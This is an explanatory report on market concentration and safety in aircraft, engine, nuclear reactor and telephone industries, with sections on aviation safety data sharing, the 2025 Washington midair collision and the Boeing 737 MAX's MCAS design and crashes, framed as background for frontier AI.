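# Safety records of concentrated industries: aircraft, jet engines, nuclear reactors and the Bell System, and what they imply for frontier AI

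## How concentrated these industries are and how their safety is measured

Several industries in which a single failure can kill many people are highly concentrated, meaning that a few firms hold most of the market. Airbus in Europe and Boeing in the United States build almost all large airliners. Three groups of firms build most of the engines, and a handful of vendors design the world's nuclear power reactors. Until 1984, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone network through the Bell System, its group of local telephone companies, long-distance lines, an equipment maker (Western Electric) and a laboratory (Bell Labs). Telephone outages rarely kill anyone, so the Bell System's record is more about reliability than safety.

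Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are also few, and people disagree about whether that makes the technology safer. Five firms are easier for a regulator to watch than fifty, and they can share what they learn. But a flaw in one widely used design reaches many users at once, and a government will hesitate to shut down a supplier that nobody can replace. The older industries have decades of experience with these benefits and risks.

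### The firms and their shares

Airbus (2026) delivered 793 commercial aircraft in 2025 and Boeing (2026) delivered 600, or 57% and 43% of their combined total. The gap narrowed in the first ten months of 2026, when Airbus delivered 621 jets, according to dpa-AFX's *Airbus muss bis Jahresende noch rund 250 Jets ausliefern* (2026), and Boeing delivered 524, according to Head Topics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026). Each maker's order book equals about eleven years of production, according to Forecast International's *Airbus and Boeing Report December 2025 Commercial Aircraft Orders and Deliveries* (2026), so an airline that wants to change supplier faces a long wait.

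The fleet already in service looks a little less concentrated, because it includes small regional jets and propeller aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted 30,300 active aircraft from 26 manufacturers in June 2025 in *The global commercial aircraft fleet* (2025). Boeing made 40% of them and Airbus 39%. The two companies made all the widebodies, the twin-aisle jets that fly long routes, with Boeing at 60% and Airbus at 40%.

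Aviation Week's *Commercial Engine Deliveries (2025-34)* (2024) forecast that CFM International would supply 56% of engines over ten years, Pratt & Whitney 22%, General Electric (GE) 12%, Rolls-Royce 7% and Pratt & Whitney's Canadian arm 3%. GE and the French company Safran each own half of CFM, according to Key.Aero, so the number of engine makers depends on whether CFM is counted separately from its owners.

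Reactors are harder to summarise because the operating plants come from several generations of vendors, some of them long defunct. World Nuclear Association's *Plans For New Reactors Worldwide* reports about 440 operating reactors in 31 countries. It also lists every unit under construction by model. A count of that list, excluding suspended projects, gives roughly 70 units, about four-fifths of which belong to three design families: Russia's VVER (24), China's Hualong One (20) and China's CAP series (12). IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors whose construction began in the past decade use Chinese or Russian designs.

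The Bell System served about four-fifths of American telephones before its break-up. Small independent companies served the rest, mostly in rural areas, and rarely competed with Bell for customers.

### How the suppliers became so few

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, the third maker of large jets, in 1997, after McDonnell Douglas had already lost most of its market share. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997), McDonnell Douglas's share of the value of outstanding orders fell from around 19% in 1988 to around 6% in 1996, while Boeing's rose to 64%. The US Federal Trade Commission interviewed some forty airlines in its review of the deal. Its majority concluded that McDonnell Douglas had underinvested for decades and that most airlines would no longer consider its aircraft. The majority found that the company no longer had any influence on competition,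 though it did not call it a failing company.

Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga disagreed in a separate FTC statement. She accepted that a remedy might be hard to find but would have pursued the case further. The European Commission did see competition problems but did not consider making Boeing sell the Douglas airliner business. The US government had told the Commission that the business was unlikely to survive alone as a maker of new aircraft. Blocking the merger might therefore have kept a third manufacturer in the market for a while, but not one that could compete seriously.

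The number of reactor vendors fell because demand for new reactors did. Four American firms (Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox) sold most of the country's plants during the boom of the 1960s and early 1970s. U.S. utilities then cancelled many orders as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose, and they ordered almost no new reactors for decades. Combustion Engineering's nuclear business eventually became part of Westinghouse, and Babcock & Wilcox stopped selling large reactors.

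### Putting a number on concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) defines it as the sum of the squared market shares, with the shares in percent. One firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a duopoly split 60 to 40 scores 60² + 40² = 5,200. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when the number of firms falls or when one firm pulls ahead of the others. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, so a 60/40 duopoly is as concentrated as a market with 1.9 equal-sized firms.

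When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. The US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presumes that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market harms competition. Boeing's purchase combined shares of 64% and 6%, which added 2 × 64 × 6 = 768 points. Airbus held the remaining 30%, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) gave the same figure for Airbus's share of sales.

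| Market | Shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Large jets on order, end of 1996 | Boeing 64, Airbus 30, McDonnell Douglas 6 | 5,032 |
| The same orders after the merger | Boeing 70, Airbus 30 | 5,800 |
| Airbus and Boeing deliveries, 2025 | Airbus 57, Boeing 43 | about 5,100 |
| Widebody jets in service, June 2025 | Boeing 60, Airbus 40 | 5,200 |
| Engine forecast, CFM as a separate firm | 56, 25, 12, 7 | about 3,950 |
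| Engine forecast, CFM split between its owners | 40, 28, 25, 7 | about 3,060 |
| Engine forecast, CFM counted as part of GE | 68, 25, 7 | about 5,300 |

The three-maker market of 1996 and the two-maker market of 2025 have almost the same score because Airbus's growth has offset the loss of a competitor, although the first score uses shares of order value and the second uses shares of aircraft delivered. Treating the two markets as equally concentrated may be reasonable when the concern is prices. It is less useful for judging safety, because the index doesn't measure how many separate designs are in use or whether a buyer could turn to a third supplier if one of the two had to stop production. The score also depends on how joint ventures are counted. In the engine rows, three defensible ways of treating one joint venture change the score by more than 2,000 points, even though the engines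 are the same.

### Concentration at different levels

An industry can have few makers and many operators. The European Commission's merger decision identified 561 airlines flying Western-built jets from manufacturers still in the market, although the twelve largest flew about half the world's jetliners. Airbus delivered 793 aircraft to 91 customers in 2025, each with its own maintenance staff and its own reasons to complain.

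France's nuclear industry is concentrated in both design and operation. One vendor, Framatome, supplied the country's reactors, and one utility, Électricité de France, runs them. In the United States, four main vendors supplied plants to dozens of utilities. In China, several state-owned companies operate their own plants but are building the same reactor design, the Hualong One, so design is more concentrated than operation. In the Bell System, AT&T's subsidiaries designed the switches, made them, and ran the network that used them.

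For defects, concentration often matters most at the level of the individual design. A generic defect is a fault in a shared part, material or program that is present in every unit of a type, so the number of aircraft exposed depends on the size of that type's fleet, whatever the maker's market share. IATA counted 4,558 Boeing 737-800s in service, about a quarter of all single-aisle jets and 15% of the active fleet.

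### What a safety regulator approves and orders

Aviation regulators work at the same levels. The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and its European counterpart first approve a design by granting a type certificate. The manufacturer must show through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the model meets published standards, and its own employees do part of the checking on the regulator's behalf. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly. If a dangerous fault appears later, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair, restrict or stop flying the type. American rules provide for a directive when an unsafe condition exists in one product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, so directives specifically address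 generic defects. Nuclear regulators review designs and license individual plants, and they can order a plant to shut down. The Bell System had no close equivalent, because federal and state commissions mainly controlled its prices and profits.

### What the safety figures count

A common measure of aviation safety is deaths per passenger boarding, the number of passengers killed divided by the number of times a passenger got on an aircraft. It approximates the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, which has fallen steeply since the 1960s. Boardings suit this purpose better than kilometres because much of the danger lies in take-off and landing, which every flight includes. The figure varies widely from year to year because one crash of a full widebody can account for most of a year's deaths.

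Reactor accidents are too rare for a yearly death rate to be very useful, so engineers count lesser events. One is the unplanned scram, a sudden shutdown in which control rods go into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The industry reports scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, roughly one reactor's working year. Every scram is evidence that something disturbed the plant and that the protection worked. A falling rate usually indicates steadier operation, but a plant could also lower its rate without improving safety by widening the limits that trigger a shutdown.

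A precursor is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Suppose a test reveals that one of a plant's two emergency diesel generators would have failed to start at any time in the past month. Even if nothing went wrong that month, analysts calculate how much the faulty generator raised the probability of damage to the reactor core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts the event as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million. Counting precursors provides information about safety even in years without accidents. But the calculation depends on a model of how accidents happen, so it will miss any path to an accident that the modellers did not think of.

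Telephone engineers cared most about availability, the share of time a system is working. If a switch runs for an average time *U* between failures and takes an average time *D* to repair, its availability is *U* / (*U* + *D*). Availability measures reliability, and it can rise as safety falls. Grounding an airliner with a suspect engine cuts its availability to zero while it is grounded, but keeps it from crashing. An emergency shutdown lowers a reactor's availability to protect its core, while a reactor that keeps running through a fault has high availability until the fault causes damage. Availability and safety align only where stopping is itself dangerous, as with an engine in flight or a telephone line during a fire.

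### Why rare accidents prove so little

Suppose a new airliner has made *n* flights without an accident. If each flight has the same independent probability *p* of an accident, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p*, the largest value still reasonably compatible with that record, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

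The bound falls slowly. To show with that confidence that an aircraft type has no more than one fatal accident in five million flights, airlines would have to fly it fifteen million times without a fatal accident. That would take a fleet of 400 aircraft, each making five flights a day, about twenty years. Reactors would need longer. Ten years without a core accident anywhere would give about 4,400 reactor-years, and a bound of roughly one accident in 1,500 reactor-years. International nuclear safety advisers have long set a target of one in 10,000 for existing plants. To confirm that from experience alone, the present world fleet would have to run for almost seventy years without a core accident.

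Having few designs makes it possible to learn the risks of each one sooner, because each accumulates more flights. Thirty million accident-free flights on a single design lower the bound on its accident risk to one in ten million. If the same flights were split equally among ten designs, the bound for each would be one in a million. But the rule assumes that the risk stays constant, and a defect may break that assumption. If a part cracks only after 20,000 flights, a million flights by young aircraft are no evidence about old ones, and the cracks may eventually appear across the whole fleet.

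Comparisons over time are also unreliable when accidents are rare. Suppose there were ten fatal accidents in one decade and five in the next, with the same number of flights in each. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance would split the fifteen accidents at least that favourably about 15% of the time.

Even with better counts, it would be hard to tell whether concentration affected safety, because each industry has only one history. Flying became safer as large airliners went from three makers to two, but the aircraft, pilot training and the rules also changed in those years, and nobody can rerun the period with McDonnell Douglas still a strong competitor. The four industries are also hard to compare because they differ in almost every way, from the physics of the hazard to how the firms earned their money. Causation may also run the other way. Airlines stopped buying McDonnell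 Douglas aircraft because they thought them inferior, so better products can cause concentration as well as result from it. Particular mechanisms are easier to check. For example, investigators can find out whether a warning about a faulty valve reached the other plants that used the valve, or whether a manager cut a test because a competitor was about to launch.

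## Why commercial flying became safe: market structure, regulation and shared learning

Commercial aviation offers the strongest apparent case that a concentrated industry can be safe. A passenger's risk of dying on a flight has fallen nearly fortyfold in about fifty years. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra, measures this risk as worldwide deaths per boarding, including deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The table below gives the results reported in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, and its right-hand column compares each period with the one before.

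| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The last improvement looks small partly because it covers a shorter period. Over the whole half-century the risk fell by about 7% a year, halving every decade, and the pace did not slow as accidents became rarer. The risk kept falling during the pandemic. Gallagher's *Steady Improvement* (2024) puts it at one death per 11.1 million boardings in the two years before the outbreak and one per 17 million from March 2020 to the end of 2022.

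In 2025 the risk was close to the 2018–22 average. The United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, counted 78 deaths per billion passengers, or one per 12.8 million, up from 65 per billion in 2024. IATA (2026) attributes more than 77% of the year's onboard deaths to two crashes. On 29 January a PSA Airlines regional jet, flying for American Airlines, collided with a US Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. On 12 June Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. IATA counted eight fatal accidents in 2025 and ICAO counted four, probably because ICAO's figure covers only scheduled flights, while IATA's also includes charters and repositioning flights.

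Barnett and Reig Torra mainly measured the trend rather than explaining it. Barnett suggests some causes, including collision-avoidance systems, better training, and the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American accidents. None of these obviously depends on how many firms build aircraft.

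### From a crash to a change on every aircraft

The United States keeps accident investigation separate from regulation. The NTSB works out why an aircraft crashed and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them, whereas the FAA can. The separation matters because the FAA approved the aircraft, the airline's procedures and the route, so the mistake may have been its own.

A flight that landed safely helped investigators explain two fatal Boeing 737 crashes. In March 1991, a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board, and the NTSB could not establish the cause. In September 1994, a USAir 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. In June 1996, an Eastwind Airlines 737 suddenly yawed and rolled while approaching Richmond, Virginia, but the crew regained control and landed. Investigators now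 had an intact aircraft to examine and pilots to interview. Laboratory tests showed that a valve in the rudder's hydraulic control unit could jam when hot fluid entered a very cold unit, and that the rudder could then move in the opposite direction to the one the pilot commanded. The NTSB eventually concluded that this reversal was the most likely cause of both crashes.

The FAA first ordered airlines to fit a redesigned valve. A later engineering review found other ways for the rudder system to fail, and in 2002 the agency issued an airworthiness directive that gave airlines six years to install a new rudder control system on their 737s. Foreign regulators generally adopt such directives for their own airlines. The final deadline came seventeen years after the first crash.

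Concentration helped with the repair, because Boeing could design one replacement for thousands of aircraft flown by hundreds of airlines. A large fleet probably also made the fault easier to find. Three similar events on one type pointed to a common cause, but they might have gone unexplained if each had happened on a different type. The same uniformity, however, had put the suspect design into the whole fleet.

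### Learning from flights that landed safely

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a routine way to warn pilots at TWA.

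The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that failure. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding each report to a public database, and they issue alerts about urgent hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days will usually escape a fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

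Reports like these depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing to write it down. Flight recorders capture some of the problems that people miss or don't report. James Higgins, a professor of aviation, explains in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* that analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights as well as crashes. For example, they can see that aircraft are approaching a particular runway too fast before one runs off the end.

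The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools recordings and reports from many airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes the airlines' identities from the results, so that competitors and the FAA's enforcement staff cannot use the results against the airline that supplied the data. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the participants included 46 scheduled airlines and five manufacturers, and the data came from operators that carried out 99% of American commercial airline operations.

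The FAA gives an example of what pooled data can reveal. Terrain warning systems alert pilots who are flying too close to the ground, and have almost eliminated the accidents this causes on American passenger flights. But voluntary reports showed that the systems sometimes sounded when the aircraft was in no danger, and that pilots were starting to disregard them. ASIAS analysts identified the conditions that triggered the false alerts. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint body of industry and government, then developed two measures to reduce them, and reported false alerts fell. A single airline might have blamed a few such alerts on a faulty unit or an unusual airport, but data from many airlines let analysts see the pattern without waiting for a pilot to ignore a genuine warning.

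### How much credit CAST deserves

The FAA and the industry formed CAST in 1997 to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years. Its members include regulators, airlines, unions and manufacturers. They study accidents and pooled data, choose safety measures by consensus, and carry them out voluntarily. By 2018 they had adopted more than a hundred.

SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* attributes an 83% fall in the fatality rate to these measures. The FAA gives the same figure for 1998 to 2008 but credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The FAA's version is easier to defend, because there was no comparable group of American airlines outside the programme and some of the measures overlapped with regulation. For instance, CAST promoted terrain warning systems, but the FAA also made them compulsory in a 2000 rule.

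Worldwide, risk per boarding was already halving every decade before CAST existed. At that rate, American risk would have ended the decade at 50% of its starting level. It ended at 17%, about two-thirds lower. That gap is a rough and generous estimate of CAST's contribution, since newer aircraft and new rules account for some of it, although the worldwide trend might have slowed without efforts like CAST. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes industry consortia as key to better safety in aviation. The 83% fall in American risk is consistent with that view but cannot establish it.

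### Why airlines do not compete on safety

Higgins says that CAST decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety, and he points out that they do not advertise themselves as safer than their rivals.

They would have trouble supporting such a claim. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) estimates that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight in the safest group of countries had a 1 in 24.3 million chance of dying in 2008–17. By the rule of three, an airline would need about 73 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its risk was no higher than that. At two million flights a year, this would take more than 36 years. Passengers therefore cannot tell a very safe airline from a slightly less safe one by its record, and an airline that spends more on safety may win few customers by doing so.

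Advertising safety also reminds people that aircraft crash, and a crash can frighten passengers away from airlines that weren't involved. An airline loses little by sharing a warning. Its competitors fly the same models into the same airports, so the airlines can learn from each other. TWA would have gained a great deal from United's warning in 1974, and United would have lost nothing by sharing it.

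These incentives work only if reporting is safe for the people who do it. Without confidentiality, an airline that reported its problems would give regulators, journalists and lawyers evidence against it, while one that hid them would look better. The understanding is also limited in scope. Airlines still compete on fares and costs, and manufacturers still compete to sell aircraft. Boeing was competing with Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

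### Warnings that nobody acted on

The 2025 Washington collision shows that gathering data is not enough to prevent accidents. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), prepared for the NTSB, describes what the reporting systems contained before the collision. People had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. Radar and other tracking data showed them passing within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month. On the helicopter route involved, 49% of helicopters had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

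Few of the people who needed this information knew about it. The Army's safety reporting system contained no reports of near misses in the area, and the Army did not routinely analyse its helicopters' flight data. Close encounters had no standard definition, and estimates of their number conflicted. In March 2025, FlightGlobal reported an early count of 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024. The count came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time", according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy.

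The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes a helicopter route that ran directly beneath the path of landing airliners. Local controllers had raised concerns about the area, and the FAA had not acted on their recommendations. The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA. An investigator inside the FAA would have had to criticise their own employer. On the day of the NTSB's final meeting, the FAA (2026) announced a reorganisation that would put the whole agency under one safety management system.

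The FAA alone manages civilian air traffic in the United States and had access to the data, so competition did not keep these warnings apart. Concentrating information in one organisation lets people see a pattern, but somebody still has to look for it and have the authority to move the route.

### Comparing periods

If having few manufacturers made flying safe, risk should have fallen more slowly when there were more of them. In the early 1970s airlines could buy large jets from Boeing, McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and several European firms. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Risk fell by a factor of 1.9 per decade between 1968–77 and 1988–97, before the duopoly, and by a factor of about 2.4 per decade between 1988–97 and 2018–22.

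The somewhat faster fall in the later years is consistent with a benefit from the duopoly, but it is weak evidence of one. Airliners stay in service for decades, so the 1997 merger changed the world's fleet slowly, and McDonnell Douglas jets kept flying long afterwards. Much of the acceleration came in 2008–17. MIT News' *Study: Commercial air travel is safer than ever* describes sharp improvements in China and Eastern Europe as the most noticeable changes of that decade. Airlines in both places had been replacing Soviet-designed aircraft with Western ones, so better aircraft may explain some of the improvement, but this doesn't show that having fewer manufacturers made the aircraft better.

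Changes in market concentration are also a poor explanation for the improvement in safety. The concentration index was almost the same in 2025 as just before the 1997 merger, while the risk per boarding fell roughly tenfold between 1988–97 and 2018–22. Concentration may still have been one of the conditions that allowed the improvement.

### Comparing countries

Airlines worldwide buy from the same manufacturers, but their passengers face very different risks. By Barnett's figures, the chance of dying per boarding in 2008–17 was one in 33.2 million in the safest countries, one in 7.4 million in an intermediate group, and one in 1.2 million in the rest. In 2018–22, the least safe of three groups had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest. Barnett compares nations because governments set many important safety rules for airlines and airports.

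China's airlines flew mostly Boeing and Airbus jets, as did many airlines in other rapidly developing countries. Their passengers' risk in 2008–17 was one in 79.6 million boardings in China, compared with one in 7.4 million in the other countries that Barnett classed as "advancing".

Countries also improved at different speeds while buying from the same two companies. Barnett (2013), in *Moving Up*, found that the advancing countries cut their risk per flight from one in 2 million in 2000–07 to one in 6.6 million in 2008–12, while the least developed countries did not improve. An earlier study, *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (1989), found that the national airlines of Communist and Third World countries had eight times the risk of those from industrialised Western countries, and that their routes did not explain the difference. But the Communist airlines relied heavily on Soviet aircraft,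 so that comparison mixes the effects of the airline with those of the manufacturer.

Differences in aircraft type may also explain part of the modern gap. Airlines in poorer countries use more turboprops, smaller propeller aircraft that had about four times the accident rate of jets in 2025. But in IATA's figures for jets alone, African airlines averaged 5.37 accidents per million flights over 2021–25, against 1.16 for European ones. The African average rests on only about three accidents a year, and IATA counts accidents that cause serious damage as well as fatal ones, so the exact ratio means little. Still, a difference that large is hard to attribute to the manufacturers, though African airlines may fly older jets.

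Operators and regulators are the more likely explanation. Airlines that had passed IATA's operational safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for airlines outside the programme. The audit may not have caused all of that difference, since well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit. ICAO audits governments, and their average score for safety oversight was only 69% in 2025. Common weaknesses included too few qualified staff and failure to fix problems inspectors had already found.

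Accident investigation varies just as much. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the reports they owed on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and African governments had completed 19%. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had the best record, at 81%. Its airlines still had the second-highest accident rate of any region from 2021 to 2025, so finishing a report evidently does little unless an airline or a regulator acts on it.

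### What few manufacturers make easier

Comparisons between countries don't show the benefit of a manufacturer making its aircraft safer, because passengers benefit in every country that flies them. Barnett notes that the risk in today's higher-risk countries is about what it was in the safest ones 40 to 50 years ago. Better aircraft could account for a good part of that improvement, and so could the training methods and international standards that spread along with them.

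Having few manufacturers also makes them easier to bring together. A CAST membership list includes Airbus, Boeing and GE, with GE also representing its engine rivals Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce. Three representatives could speak for the companies behind nearly every large jet and its engines. When CAST wants a change to a cockpit display, it has to persuade only a few engineering departments, which can then send instructions to every airline that flies the model. With twenty manufacturers, each would have to analyse the problem and certify its own solution, and the smaller ones might not have the staff to attend meetings.

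Airlines did not need a concentrated industry to pool their data. Dozens of them, including direct competitors, joined ASIAS once they had legal protection and a neutral organisation to hold the information. Having few manufacturers mainly makes it faster to correct a fault on thousands of aircraft after someone has found it.

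## How rivalry with Airbus shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus compete for almost every large order from airlines, and the Boeing 737 MAX came out of that competition. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manual.

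The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its judgements should be read with some caution, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own emails and design documents.

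### From a new aircraft to new engines

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing's competing model was the 737NG (Next Generation), the third generation of a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees in January 2011 that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. He preferred an entirely new small airliner, which might arrive towards the end of the decade.

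Boeing changed its plans because of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011 American's chief executive called Boeing's to warn him that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets, according to a New York Times account that the House committee repeats. On 20 July American announced an order for 260 aircraft of the A320 family, half of them neos. It also committed to 100 current-model 737s and 100 of a re-engined version that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing launched the re-engined version six weeks later, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

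The aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million. On those figures, the $7 billion saving equals the profit on roughly 470 to 580 aircraft. Boeing would also have lost sales during the extra years needed to develop a new design, because airlines could already order the A320neo.

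### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Airlines that already flew 737s wanted their pilots to move to the new model with little retraining. The FAA sorts this "differences training" into five levels, from A, which may only require reading a bulletin, to E, which requires time in a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing aimed for no more than 16 hours of level B training, which requires a lecture or computer course and a test. Boeing reportedly promised Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, a price cut of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

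The training objective limited what Boeing could change in the cockpit. Most airliners designed since the early 1980s have a central display that shows faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 did not have one, and its older warnings did not meet current rules. In a 2012 internal presentation obtained by the House committee, Boeing warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. Boeing asked for an exception, arguing that the change was impractical, and the FAA granted it. Some experts believe that a modern display could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

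### Why the larger engines led to MCAS

The original 737 sat low so that passengers could board by stairs and ground crews could load bags by hand. The 737NG's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The MAX's engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings and lengthened the nose gear by about eight inches.

The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX tended to pitch up further as it approached a stall. In a steep test turn that the FAA requires, pilots pulling back on the control column felt its resistance slacken, although the rules call for a smooth change in force. Boeing considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not work well enough, so it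 chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

When a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack is too high, MCAS brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Tilting the whole stabilizer has a stronger and more lasting effect than moving the elevators, the panels on its rear edge that pilots use to control the nose from moment to moment.

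The MAX carried two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight.

At first MCAS could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees.

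MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Pilots could reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS would soon tilt it again if the sensor still showed a high angle. Enough of these movements could leave the elevators too weak to raise the nose. To stop them, the pilots had to recognise the problem and cut electrical power to the stabilizer with two other switches.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an air force refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the control column.

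### What Boeing's engineers asked and what pilots were not told

Boeing's staff noticed each of the main weaknesses in MCAS before the MAX entered service. In December 2015 an employee who did certification work for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016 another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month a test pilot had difficulty with repeated MCAS activations. An engineer wrote that this was probably not a safety issue, but acknowledged that a pilot who tried to counteract MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

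The safety analysis depended heavily on how quickly pilots would react. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". But Boeing documents published by the House committee gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that finding with the FAA, its customers or their pilots.

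The minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to use the name internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the programme's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

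Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators and airlines, by name and as a new system. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, said the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they would find useful. That may have been part of the reason, but records of the 2013 meeting refer to the cost of changing manuals and training.

### The two crashes

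On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

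The next morning, the same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to keep control. Thirteen minutes after takeoff, the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

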